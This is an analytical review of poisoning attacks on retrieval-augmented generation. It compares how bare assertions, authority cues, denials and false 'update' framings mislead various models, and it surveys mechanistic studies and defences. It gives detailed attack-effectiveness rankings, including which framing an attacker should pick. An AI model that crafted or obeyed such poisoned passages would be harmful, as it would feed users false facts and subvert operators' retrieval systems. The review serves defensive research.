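|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, bare assertion | 68% | 73% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B, authority | 87% | 86% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B, denial | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B, update | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, bare assertion | 46% | 46% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, authority | 38% | 47% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5, denial | 44% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, update | 76% | 91% | 69% |

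Only update framing had much effect on GPT-5.5. It beat the bare assertion by 30 to 45 points, a larger gain than any framing produced on Mistral.

The next table averages the three datasets for all eight models. The figures in brackets are each framing's gain over a bare assertion in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

| Model | Bare assertion | Authority | Denial | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
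| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% (+17) | 90% (+22) | 77% (+10) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% (+26) | 86% (+33) | 72% (+19) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% (+21) | 85% (+34) | 80% (+29) |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% (+13) | 74% (+26) | 77% (+30) |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% (+18) | 52% (+18) | 46% (+12) |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% (+1) | 52% (+9) | 52% (+8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% (+9) | 69% (+16) | 84% (+31) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% (−3) | 40% (−1) | 79% (+38) |

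Update framing did better than denial on all three GPT-5 models, by 3 points on GPT-5-mini, 15 on GPT-5.2 and 39 on GPT-5.5. On the other five models, denial did at least as well as update. Update was the only framing that gained at least 8 points on every model, so it would be the best choice for an attacker who didn't know which model a system used.

The injected instruction, a direct order to give the false answer, was even less consistent. It succeeded on 94% of questions with GPT-5.2, more than any framing, but on only 55% with GPT-5.5, where a false claim that the answer had changed worked considerably better.

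### Cheaper and frontier models

Zhurekbay and colleagues also divide the models into two groups. The cheaper group contains the first four models in the table above, and the frontier group contains the other four. Their averages for each group are below, and the last two columns follow from them:

| Framing | Cheaper models | Frontier models | Gain over bare assertion, cheaper | Gain over bare assertion, frontier |
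|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 54.7% | 42.8% | | |
| Authority | 73.9% | 49.3% | 19.2 points | 6.5 points |
| Denial | 83.5% | 53.2% | 28.8 points | 10.4 points |
| Update | 76.5% | 64.7% | 21.8 points | 21.9 points |

All four attacks are less effective against the frontier group. The bare assertion and update framing both fall by 12 points, so update framing keeps its full advantage over the bare assertion. Denial and authority cues lose about two-thirds of their advantage over it.

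Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can use its memory to help it resist a denial, but not to tell whether newer information exists. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

The grouping also hides some of the pattern. GPT-4o counts as a frontier model, although it is older than GPT-5-mini, which counts as a cheaper one. Update framing averages 49% on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash but 81.5% on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the two most recent OpenAI models in the comparison. That is higher than its average on the cheaper models, so these two were no more resistant to false updates than the cheaper models were.

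Newer models aren't steadily more resistant to the other framings either. Denial succeeded on 52% of questions with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-5.2 and 40% with GPT-5.5. The ranking changed this much between two versions of GPT-5, so it may well change again with later models.

### How much of the ranking is reliable

Averaging the three datasets reduces the sampling error from about ±10 points to about ±6, or about ±8 for the difference between two attacks. Chance therefore can't explain update framing's lead over denial on GPT-5.5, and it is unlikely to explain the 15-point lead on GPT-5.2. Denial probably works better than update on Mistral, where it leads by 12 points, but its 5-point lead over authority there could be chance. The near-ties on GPT-4o and DeepSeek are too close to rank. Denial appeared to add nothing on GPT-5.5, but a true gain of up to about 7 points would be consistent with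 that result.

Substring scoring could favour both the denial and update framings, since both name the true answer, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between them on GPT-5.5. It could explain the gap only if GPT-5.5 mentioned both answers after reading an update but just the true one after reading a denial.

Retrieval could distort comparisons between attacks more than comparisons between models. A passage entered the prompt only if the retriever ranked it in the top five, and Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report how often each attack's passage ranked that high. AuthChain's passage doesn't copy the question, so the retriever may have missed it more often, which would make authority cues look weaker than they are. But the retriever was the same for every model, so it can't explain why one attack succeeds on Mistral and fails on GPT-5.5. DenialRAG misled Mistral on 89% of the Natural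 Questions items, so its passage must have been in the prompt for nearly all of them. If GPT-5.5 was tested on the same questions, its prompt usually contained the denial too, but it gave the target answer only 44% of the time.

The comparison comes from a preprint by the team that created DenialRAG, who also had to run the rival attacks themselves. They had an interest in DenialRAG doing well, so the GPT-5.5 result, which goes against that interest, is more believable.

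The GPT-4o results are harder to accept. CorruptRAG reports that its prose version succeeded on at least 85% of questions in every dataset for four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o. Zhurekbay and colleagues report 44%, 57% and 36% for what should be the same attack on GPT-4o. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, which probably made the questions harder to attack, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 30 to 50 points. GPT-4o also resisted the bare assertion better than any other model in their comparison, so a difference in the prompt or the version of GPT-4o could be responsible. If CorruptRAG's figures were right, update framing would average at least 75% on the frontier group, and its success rate would hardly have fallen.

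The ranking also compares whole passages, which mix several framings and differ in length. But length can't easily explain update framing's success on GPT-5.5, because CorruptRAG's prose passages are only about 30 words long, while DenialRAG's can be up to 100. A cleaner test would give GPT-5.5 two passages that differ only in whether they call the true answer outdated or a misconception.

### Two other comparisons of attacks

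The experiments in *ToxicRAG* provide a second ranking, for four small models and without a denial attack. Averaged over all the models and datasets, the success rates were:

- 35% for a bare assertion
- 45% for CorruptRAG's template
- 65% for CorruptRAG's natural prose
- 69% for AuthChain's authority cue
- 76% for ToxicRAG's own combination of an update and several authorities

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so their results for this model can be compared directly. Zhurekbay and colleagues found success rates of 53% for a bare assertion, 72% for an update and 79% for an authority cue. *ToxicRAG* reports 29%, 67% and 68%. The order is the same, but the rates for the bare assertion differ by 24 points, and authority's lead over the update is smaller in *ToxicRAG*. The studies used different retrievers, collections and scoring, so it isn't surprising that the rates differ even though the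 order is the same.

Results from small models alone would therefore suggest that an authority cue works about as well as an update, or slightly better. But the update leads by 21 points on GPT-5.2 and by 41 points on GPT-5.5. Naming more authorities might not close this gap. In *ToxicRAG*, passages that named from 5 to 25 institutions had similar success against Llama 3 8B, although each result came from a single run.

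*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks, most of which don't use framing. It includes PoisonedRAG and both versions of CorruptRAG but not AuthChain or DenialRAG, so it can only rank update framing against a bare assertion. Several of the researchers had also created CorruptRAG, so their interest in the results is opposite to that of DenialRAG's creators.

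The benchmark avoids some of the weaknesses of the other comparisons. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies instead of a text search, each test ran five times, and the results include how well each attack's passages were retrieved. The researchers also made two expanded versions of each of five datasets by adding more true passages about the questions. The table averages the five datasets for a system that also used GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions. The figures in brackets are retrieval scores, where 1 means that the system retrieved all of the poisoned passages and nothing else:

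| Collection | Bare assertion | Update, template | Update, natural prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% (0.96) | 90% (0.86) | 94% (0.97) |
| Medium expansion | 23% (0.50) | 11% (0.06) | 55% (0.50) |
| Large expansion | 6% (0.20) | 1% (0.01) | 25% (0.26) |

The retrieval scores are near 1. When a system retrieves five passages, a score that high is possible only if almost all five are poisoned, so the original collections show little about how framings compete with true evidence.

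The medium expansion is much more informative. The system retrieved the bare assertions and the natural-prose updates about equally well, but the updates succeeded more than twice as often. Retrieval can't account for the difference, so this is good evidence that update framing helps a falsehood compete with true passages, at least on GPT-4o-mini.

The template becomes much less effective in the expanded collections, mostly because the system fails to retrieve it. The researchers write in their summary that the template remains effective there, but their results show that the prose version does, not the template.

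Zhang, Xin and colleagues also ran the attacks on ten models and found all of them vulnerable, though Claude resisted false answers markedly better than the rest. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic or Google, so their ranking may not apply to either company's models.

### Rhetorical appeals in conversation

An earlier comparison used a conversation instead of retrieved passages. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, had a simulated user argue for falsehoods with five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B. They used only questions that each model had first answered correctly. The user began with a plain false statement and then sent up to three more messages, all using the same one of four approaches:

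- Repetition restated the claim.
- A logical appeal offered invented facts and reasoning.
- A credibility appeal relied on the credentials of the speaker or a source.
- An emotional appeal tried to evoke feelings such as sympathy or fear.

After each message, the researchers asked the question again without recording the exchange in the conversation. This let them see whether the model had changed its answer, even if it had replied to the user with polite agreement or a firm correction.

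The logical appeal misled the model most often in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the credibility appeal did in the other 5. Repetition and emotion never came first. The conversations misled GPT-4 on 20.7% of questions overall and Llama 2 7B on 78.2%. These are old models, and the counts don't show how large the differences between framings were.

The "logical" messages also contain more than logical argument. In one example, the user tries to convince the model that a whale swallowed Noah, not Jonah. The logical message cites the latest findings in palaeontology to argue that the only suitable whale was extinct by Jonah's time. It includes a recency cue and a specific reason to reject the true answer, much like the passages in CorruptRAG and DenialRAG. The credibility message, from a supposed expert in biblical languages, also names Jonah and explains the supposed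 mistake. In this example, then, both of the approaches that won at least once resemble a false correction.

Later work suggests that these appeals don't have a fixed order of effectiveness either, since an authority cue can make one model more resistant and another less. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated the experiment with six other models and varied who was supposedly speaking. When the speaker was presented as a supervisor, Llama 3.3 70B withstood the messages on 32% of factual questions, down from 45%, while Mistral 7B withstood them on 27%, up from 9%.

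Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, found a similar reversal with ten kinds of fallacious argument. They excluded questions on which a model accepted the false claim without any argument, so the results reflect the argument's added effect. On one set of Natural Questions items, GPT-4 withstood up to three appeals to authority 39% of the time and equivocation, which exploits a word's double meaning, 65% of the time. For the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), the figures were 81% and 19%.

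Emotional appeals never won in the original experiment, but they can sometimes work. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 first resists the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepts it after the user makes it a matter of personal trust. One conversation can't show how often this happens.

All these messages came from a user, and models may defer to users more than to retrieved documents. The results are therefore better evidence that the ranking varies by model than that any particular framing would work best in a poisoned passage.

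### Texts tuned automatically for success

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) automatically tuned poisoned texts for success without choosing a framing in advance, so the results could show which wording works.

Their published example most resembles a bare assertion with repetition. The question is which house at Harry Potter's school has the ball in a match, and the target answer is Slytherin. The tuned text says that Slytherin has it, says that this is the answer, and then repeats that Slytherin has it. It doesn't mention the true answer, call anything outdated or cite an authority.

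Texts like this averaged 31 words, compared with 115 for AuthChain's passages. On a set of Harry Potter questions put to Llama 3 8B, they succeeded 88% of the time and AuthChain's passages 54%. Their success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it varied much less than the success rates of the framings in the DenialRAG comparison.

This doesn't show that repetition is more persuasive than an update or a denial, because Hu and colleagues didn't include CorruptRAG or DenialRAG in their comparison. Their texts also had to be easy to retrieve and still work after a system split the document containing them. Restating the answer helps with both, because each fragment may still contain the claim and the question's key words.

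The questions are also a poor test of whether a model will abandon a fact it knows. A model may never have memorised a detail such as which team has the ball at one moment in a novel. In that case, the poisoned text only has to compete with the other retrieved passages.

Hu and colleagues' results do expose a weakness in all of the attack comparisons above, which test each passage with the exact question the attacker wrote it for. When they reworded the questions, as real users would, the success of the earlier attacks they tested, including AuthChain, fell by a further 40–50%, compared with 7% for their own attack. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG passages both open with the target question, so rewording might also reduce their success and could change their ranking.

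## Why would a model give up a fact it knows?

A model that accepts a false update may be doing what its operator wants. Operators use retrieval to correct a model's outdated knowledge, and a convincing false update looks just like a real one.

Some researchers give models higher scores for abandoning known facts when the context contradicts them. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) says that a model faithful to its context must fully accept new knowledge from it, even when that knowledge conflicts with parametric memory. The paper measures faithfulness by how successfully contradicting statements change the model's answers, so a model that gives up a known fact for a poisoned passage counts as faithful.

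### Changing an answer on purpose

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, used this deference to correct outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, without retraining the model. They put the new fact in the prompt, after 32 worked examples. Some examples repeat a new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some leave the answer to an unrelated question unchanged.

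They tested the method on 2,000 facts, and also tried stating the new fact without any examples. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it still preferred the original answer for other subjects that the edit shouldn't affect:

| Model and prompt | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, question reworded | Other subjects unaffected |
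|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B), no new fact | 16% | 16% | 83% |
| GPT-J, new fact alone | 99.7% | 91% | 38% |
| GPT-J, new fact and examples | 100% | 95% | 77% |
| OPT (175B), no new fact | 13% | 14% | 87% |
| OPT, new fact alone | 99.6% | 94% | 32% |
| OPT, new fact and examples | 100% | 99% | 85% |

One sentence was nearly always enough to change the preferred answer. The examples mattered mostly for stopping the change from spreading to other facts. (In a later method, *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) replaces them with specially tuned tokens meant to have the same effect.)

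The "new facts" don't have to be true. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the new fact in the prompt is that Paris is the capital of Japan. Stating a new fact alone is therefore the same as making a bare assertion, except that the operator writes it.

That exception matters because the prompt labels the statement as a new fact, so the operator is in effect vouching for it. An edit is also supposed to apply everywhere. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an edited model to change its answer to any question that depends on the fact. Few operators would want to give one retrieved passage that much authority. The scores also compare only two answers, so they don't show that these old models knew the original facts.

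The edit didn't always erase the old answer, either. With the new fact alone, the old answer lost more than half its probability in 64% of cases, compared with 99% for ROME, a method that rewrites the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues consider this an advantage for facts that vary over time, since a new president doesn't change who held the office in 2017.

### How far one passage should move the odds

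Some invented numbers show when it is reasonable to accept a contradicting passage. Suppose the question is who runs a certain company, and a model's memory puts the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the true answer over the target answer. A retrieved passage gives the target answer. Suppose also that such a passage is 20 times as likely to exist if its claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Then

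new odds on the target = old odds × 20 = 1/99 × 20 = 20/99,

which is a probability of about 17%. A sensible reader would keep the remembered answer.

Now suppose the model assigns a 5% chance to the company having replaced its head with the person the passage names. The odds on the target answer start at 5 to 95, and the same passage, though no more reliable than before, raises them to 100 to 95, or about 51%. With a factor of 20, the target answer becomes more likely than not when its starting probability is above 1/21, or just under 5%.

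Update framing may work because it claims that an answer has changed since training, which the model's memory can't rule out. Memory is good evidence against a claim that the answer was never true. If a season of *Chicago Fire* never had 23 episodes, the model's training text would be unlikely to have given that number so consistently. But if the answer changed after training, the model would have the same memory as if it hadn't changed.

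The argument is untested, but it fits the finding that GPT-5.5 is more susceptible to updates than to denials. But memory is still relevant if a passage says that an answer changed in 2019 and the model learned from text written up to 2025, because that text should mention the change.

The factor of 20 assumes mostly honest sources. Suppose a passage like this turns up 20% of the time when its claim is true and 1% of the time when it is false. If attackers plant enough false passages to raise the 1% to 2%, the factor falls to 10 and the 51% to about 34%. A model that reasonably defers to a company's own records may therefore have little reason to defer to passages from the open web, even if they look identical.

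### What reasonable deference doesn't explain

Reasonable deference can't explain why merely restating a passage persuades models. A second copy adds no evidence, so the target answer should stay at 17%.

It also doesn't easily explain why update framing works on fixed facts, such as a university's founding date. The model might be allowing for the chance that historians have corrected the date, but such corrections are unlikely for most well-known facts.

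Models also accept statements much weaker than the passage in the example. If the odds against a claim are 99 to 1, a sentence asserting it makes the claim more likely than not only if that sentence is more than 99 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. One unsourced sentence can hardly be that reliable, yet in Jeripity Venkata's test it was nearly always enough for GPT-5.5 to accept the claim.

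That result is better explained by the model taking the question to be about the document, since it mostly stopped following the planted sentence when the prompt asked for its own knowledge. On this account, the model reports what the document says without weighing the claim against its memory. Both explanations could be true of the same model, and we can't tell them apart from its final answer alone.

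### A switch between the passage and memory

A model's internal structure might help explain why it gives up a fact it knows. A language model represents each token as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). In each layer, attention heads add information to the vector from earlier tokens, such as the words of a passage. The feed-forward part adds information from its weights, where researchers think much of the model's factual memory is stored.

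Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a model affect its answer. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* to study how a model chooses between a passage and its memory. A typical prompt contains a passage stating that London is the capital of France, an instruction either to ignore the passage or to use only the passage, and a question about France's capital. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow both instructions reliably, so that they could compare its internal states when only the instruction differed.

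Patching the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from London to Paris or back. But London didn't become probable inside the model until after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

They then found a single direction in layer 16 that controls the choice. If h is the model's vector at the last token and u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the intervention is

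h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

This replaces h's component along u with a fixed amount c. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 makes it follow memory.

With the instruction deleted and c set by hand, the trained model gave both the context's answer and the remembered answer when each was called for on 83% of test items, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which hadn't been trained on the task. It scored 73%, much better than with written instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

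This is good evidence that a model can still reach a fact after reading a passage that contradicts it, since changing one number in one layer can bring the fact back. It is therefore plausible that a poisoned passage works by changing that number rather than by damaging the memory. However, Minder and colleagues changed the number with explicit instructions and direct intervention. They didn't test whether calling the true answer outdated changes it more than a bare assertion does.

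### How persuasive text redirects attention

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion using four-option questions that their Llama 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models had all answered correctly. Before each question, they placed either a neutral sentence for comparison or a logical, credibility-based or emotional appeal for one wrong option from Xu and colleagues' experiment. They then examined the cases where the appeal had made the model switch to that option.

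In every model, a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In Llama 3, the most important head is in layer 17. Restoring its output from the neutral run raised the probability of the correct option by 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42 points.

So this head doesn't appear to weigh evidence. It copies whichever option it attends to, and the appeal changes where it attends. Sun, Kong and colleagues traced the change back through three steps:

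- Attention heads in earlier layers read key words in the appeal, such as the name of a country.
- These heads change a single feature in the model's representation of each answer option.
- The later head attends most to the option with the highest value of that feature, and copies it.

To test the first step, the researchers replaced the key names with anonymous ones. Patching activations from the earlier layers of this anonymised run into the original run tended to restore the correct answer, and patching in the other direction made the appeal more successful.

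When an appeal succeeded, the head's output jumped from the code for the correct option to the code for the wrong one, with little in between. Sun, Kong and colleagues conclude that persuasion doesn't gradually reduce the model's confidence. The change may be this abrupt partly because the questions forced a choice between four options. They acknowledge that the same pathway might not operate when a model writes its answer freely, as most RAG systems require.

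This mechanism fits the copying explanation of repetition better than it fits reasonable deference. If the early heads respond to names in the text, each restatement gives them another name to respond to, whether or not it adds evidence. But that is an inference, because the experiment didn't vary the number of restatements.

Sun, Kong and colleagues found the same kind of pathway when they added an instruction to one of four web documents, urging the model to choose that document as the best source. Models may therefore process false claims and injected instructions more similarly than the difference in wording suggests.

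### When memory wins

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite failure, in which the retrieved text is correct but the model's response contradicts it or goes beyond it. In Llama 2 7B, they estimated how much each attention head drew on the retrieved text and how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's prediction of the next word.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 drew on the retrieved text more in accurate responses than in inaccurate ones. In the inaccurate responses, the later feed-forward layers added more from memory. Many of the heads most closely linked to accuracy copy information from one token to another. Disrupting those heads or amplifying those feed-forward layers reduced the probability of accurate responses more than doing the same to other heads and layers.

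Zhurekbay and colleagues cite *ReDeEP* to support their account of DenialRAG, in which the passage resolves the conflict before the model starts to answer. A poisoned passage may succeed when the copying heads work normally and the feed-forward layers add too little. Their account is still a conjecture, because *ReDeEP* didn't test false passages and Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't look inside any model.

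### Whether framing changes the mechanism

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, a study of internal mechanisms, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the framing of a user's opinion rather than of a retrieved passage. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions preceded by a user's incorrect opinion, and the models agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed a model's agreement rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points.

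In the two models that Wang and colleagues examined closely, the internal representations of beginners and experts largely overlapped, which may explain why claiming expertise had little effect. Opinions that began "I believe" were more effective than ones that began "They believe", and they also changed the models' internal states more in the final layers.

They also tracked which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each layer. Without a user's opinion, the model came to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19. With one, it never strongly favoured the correct answer and moved towards the user's answer instead. Layers 16 to 19 are close to where Minder and colleagues found their switch in the same model, and to the layer-17 head in Llama 3. The three experiments used different tasks and may not have found the same mechanism, but they all suggest that the outcome is largely settled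 around the middle of the model.

None of these studies compares an update with a denial or a bare assertion. Minder and colleagues vary the instruction, and Sun, Kong and colleagues pool their three kinds of appeal in the main results. Du, Wastl and colleagues vary the wording in 19 ways, but they measure the models' answers. A researcher could combine the methods fairly simply by giving a model the same false claim in each framing and measuring u · h, its position along Minder and colleagues' direction. If an update moved it further towards the context than a denial did, that would be the first direct evidence of why the two framings differ.

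### What written reasoning could add

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem to make it easier to find out why they accept a correction. If the model writes that its knowledge may be out of date, that supports the explanation that it is reasonably deferring to the passage. If it just quotes the passage, it is more likely to be copying or answering from the document out of habit.

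No study appears to have examined such reasoning when models accept or reject a false correction in a retrieved passage. The nearest work again concerns users' opinions. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compares how strongly three open models favour the user's answer or the unbiased one at each layer, with and without written reasoning. According to its subtitle, reasoning mitigates sycophancy but also masks it. Reasoning could also mask copying from retrieved passages, since a model might copy the false answer first and then write a plausible explanation about newer information. To rule that out, researchers would have to check whether editing the written reasoning changes the answer.

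## Can a system resist false corrections and still accept true ones?

A useful defence has to reject false corrections and accept true ones, even when the two look the same. If an operator told the model to ignore any passage that contradicts its memory, the model would reject every false correction, but it would also reject true ones. A model trained before the summer of 2026, for example, would go on naming Argentina as world champions.

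Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five published defences against the framings they compared. All five act when a user asks a question, after the poisoned passage has entered the collection.

### How five defences decide what to believe

The simplest defence rewords the user's question before the retriever searches. Many poisoned passages open with a copy of the target question, so a reworded question should match them less closely. This defence doesn't check whether claims are true, so if the retriever still finds a poisoned passage, the model reads it as before.

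InstructRAG changes the prompt. Zhurekbay and colleagues say it adds sceptical instructions that encourage the model to evaluate the passages critically. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, say it asks the model for a rationale that connects its answer to the passages. In both descriptions, the model still reads the false passage's arguments and has to judge them itself.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) filters passages in two stages. The first stage sorts them into two groups by the similarity of their vectors and removes a group that is unusually tight, because several versions of one falsehood tend to form such a group. A lone false passage doesn't, so the system also checks how much wording the passages share, to avoid removing clean passages along with it. In the second stage, the model writes out its own knowledge about the question and compares this with the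 remaining passages. It discards irrelevant or conflicting material, then chooses whether to answer from its own knowledge or from the passages.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which relies on voting. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. In one version, the system counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, keeps the common keywords, and has the model write a final answer from them without seeing the passages again. If three passages date the iPhone SE to March 2016 and one dates it to April 2015, March wins by three votes to one, even if the false passage includes a convincing explanation of why the March date is wrong.

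Another version votes on one token at a time. The system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads each passage separately. If the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by more than a threshold η, the system chooses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would produce without any passages. Each passage can contribute at most 1 to a token's total, so k′ false passages can reduce a lead by at most k′. If A and B are the totals that the clean passages give to their two leading tokens, an attacker can't change the choice when

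A − B > η + k′.

Xiang and colleagues use arguments like this to guarantee that some answers stay correct however the false passages are worded. Using keyword voting with Mistral 7B, they could guarantee correct answers to 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, when an attacker wrote one of the ten passages, but to none when the attacker wrote five.

AstuteRAG, a method by Wang and colleagues, treats the model's memory as one more source. The model writes a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information. It then sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups by what they claim, proposes an answer for each group, and picks the answer it considers most reliable. Labels show which passage came from memory. The model still reads the false passage, so a good explanation in it can influence the choice.

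### Results by framing

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran the five defences on six of their eight models. Averaged over those models and the three datasets, their attack success rates were:

| Defence | Bare assertion | Authority | Denial | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 76% | 74% |
| Reworded question | 49% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| InstructRAG | 30% | 40% | 47% | 42% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 44% | 44% | 61% |
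| RobustRAG | 19% | 19% | 18% | 20% |
| AstuteRAG | 31% | 40% | 47% | 39% |

Voting was the most effective defence, and it almost eliminated the differences between framings. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, for example, it cut the success rate of denial from 89% to 17%. This makes sense because the false passage's reasons for rejecting the true answer can affect only that passage's own vote.

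Most of the remaining successes were on HotpotQA, where denial succeeded on 31% of questions under RobustRAG, compared with 14% on Natural Questions and 10% on MS-MARCO. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage, so a clean passage read alone may not contain an answer to vote for.

Rewording the question helped little against AuthChain. The 3-point drop is much smaller than the one Hu and colleagues found for earlier attacks, so the benefit may depend on how much the wording changes.

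Sceptical instructions worked better against bare assertions than against passages that explain the true answer away. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, they cut the success rate of bare assertions from 49% to 21%, but denial passages still succeeded on 46% of questions and update passages on 41%. The benefit also varied greatly by model. Averaged over the three datasets, the success rate of denial passages fell from 69% to 22% on GPT-5.2, but only from 90% to 87% on Mistral-7B.

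AstuteRAG was even less consistent, as the results for update framing show:

| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 72% | 72% | 23% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 62% | 58% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 50% | 67% | 19% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 29% | 61% | 18% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 24% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 14% | 36% | 11% | 49% |

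On Natural Questions alone, AstuteRAG cut the success rate of update framing from 82% to 4% on GPT-5.2 but only from 83% to 66% on GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues warn that AstuteRAG needs a model that reasons and follows instructions well. That may explain the weak results on Mistral-7B, but it is less convincing for GPT-5-mini, which responded well to InstructRAG's instructions.

Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't test the defences on GPT-5.5, the model on which update framing had its largest advantage.

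### Why an explanation can survive a filter

A filter that detects conflicts between passages still needs a way to select which passage to remove. A bare assertion that the iPhone SE came out in April 2015 gives no reason to prefer that date. But if a passage presents the date as an update, it already explains why another passage gives a different one, so the conflict seems to confirm the update.

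Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest this explanation for the attacks that survived TrustRAG, but their results only partly support it. TrustRAG reduced update framing by just 13 points on average, which fits the explanation. But it reduced denial by 32 points, although DenialRAG's passages also explain the conflict, and it hardly affected the bare assertion. The difference between denial and update makes more sense if the filter relies on memory, which can't rule out a recent change.

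The results for TrustRAG may also understate how well it works. Zhou and colleagues tested it against a single PoisonedRAG passage, using Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The first stage cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 50%, and both stages together cut it to 9%. Zhurekbay and colleagues report a drop from 56% to 47% for the same attack, model and dataset, which looks more like the effect of the first stage alone. If the second stage wasn't working properly in their test, the comparison is weak evidence about filtering by conflict.

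Letting the model search further doesn't solve the problem either. *Architecture Matters* (2026) tests an "agentic" system, in which the model uses search tools and can cross-check what it finds. Plain contradictions succeeded 14.9% of the time and CorruptRAG's prose updates 43.8%, but the gap is only approximate because the two rates cover differently selected questions. The system repeated phrases such as "outdated" and "latest data" in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for an ordinary RAG system. More searching may have given the model more chances to absorb the attacker's explanation.

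*Cordon-MAS* (2026) proposes converting passages into structured claims before any model acts on them. This should remove persuasive prose, but "the March date is outdated" is also a claim. Keeping such claims preserves the framing, while dropping them means that genuine updates also lose their explanation of why they disagree with older documents.

### Warning the model about deception

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues warn the model about the evidence instead of checking it, because their revised evidence was hard to disprove. Their method, Deceptive Intent Shielding, uses a second model, the analyst, to read the evidence and infer how its writer may be trying to mislead, for instance by citing sources selectively. The system puts this analysis before the evidence as a warning.

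The warnings lowered belief in false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. GPT-5 had rated the hardest claims 3.91 out of 5 after reading the revised evidence. That rating fell to 2.81 with GPT-4.1 as the analyst, 3.37 with another copy of GPT-5 and 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B. All three ratings are still well above the 1.94 that GPT-5 gave the claims without any evidence.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the false evidence, which may have helped it recognise the deception. A real defender usually wouldn't know which model the attacker had used, so Qwen's average reduction of 11% may be more realistic than GPT-4.1's 32%.

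It is also unclear whether the analyst detects deception. To show that intent is recognisable, Wan, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the evidence as supporting or opposing the claim, and it labelled about 99% as supporting. But honest evidence for a true claim is also supporting, so this test doesn't distinguish it from deceptive evidence. The claims in their main experiment were all false, so a warning that made the model suspicious of everything would have scored just as well. An operator could rely on the method only if it also left belief in true claims mostly intact.

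### Asking the model to check for itself

A model may also resist without filters or voting. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, call this its self-correction ability, and they tested it by changing a few sentences in the system's instructions. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG passages succeeded on Natural Questions items:

| Added instruction | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen-Max |
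|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer short | 91% | 81% | 89% |
| Check the passages for false information | 61% | 51% | 39% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 64% | 38% | 46% |
| Check the passages and use real-world knowledge | 44% | 24% | 27% |

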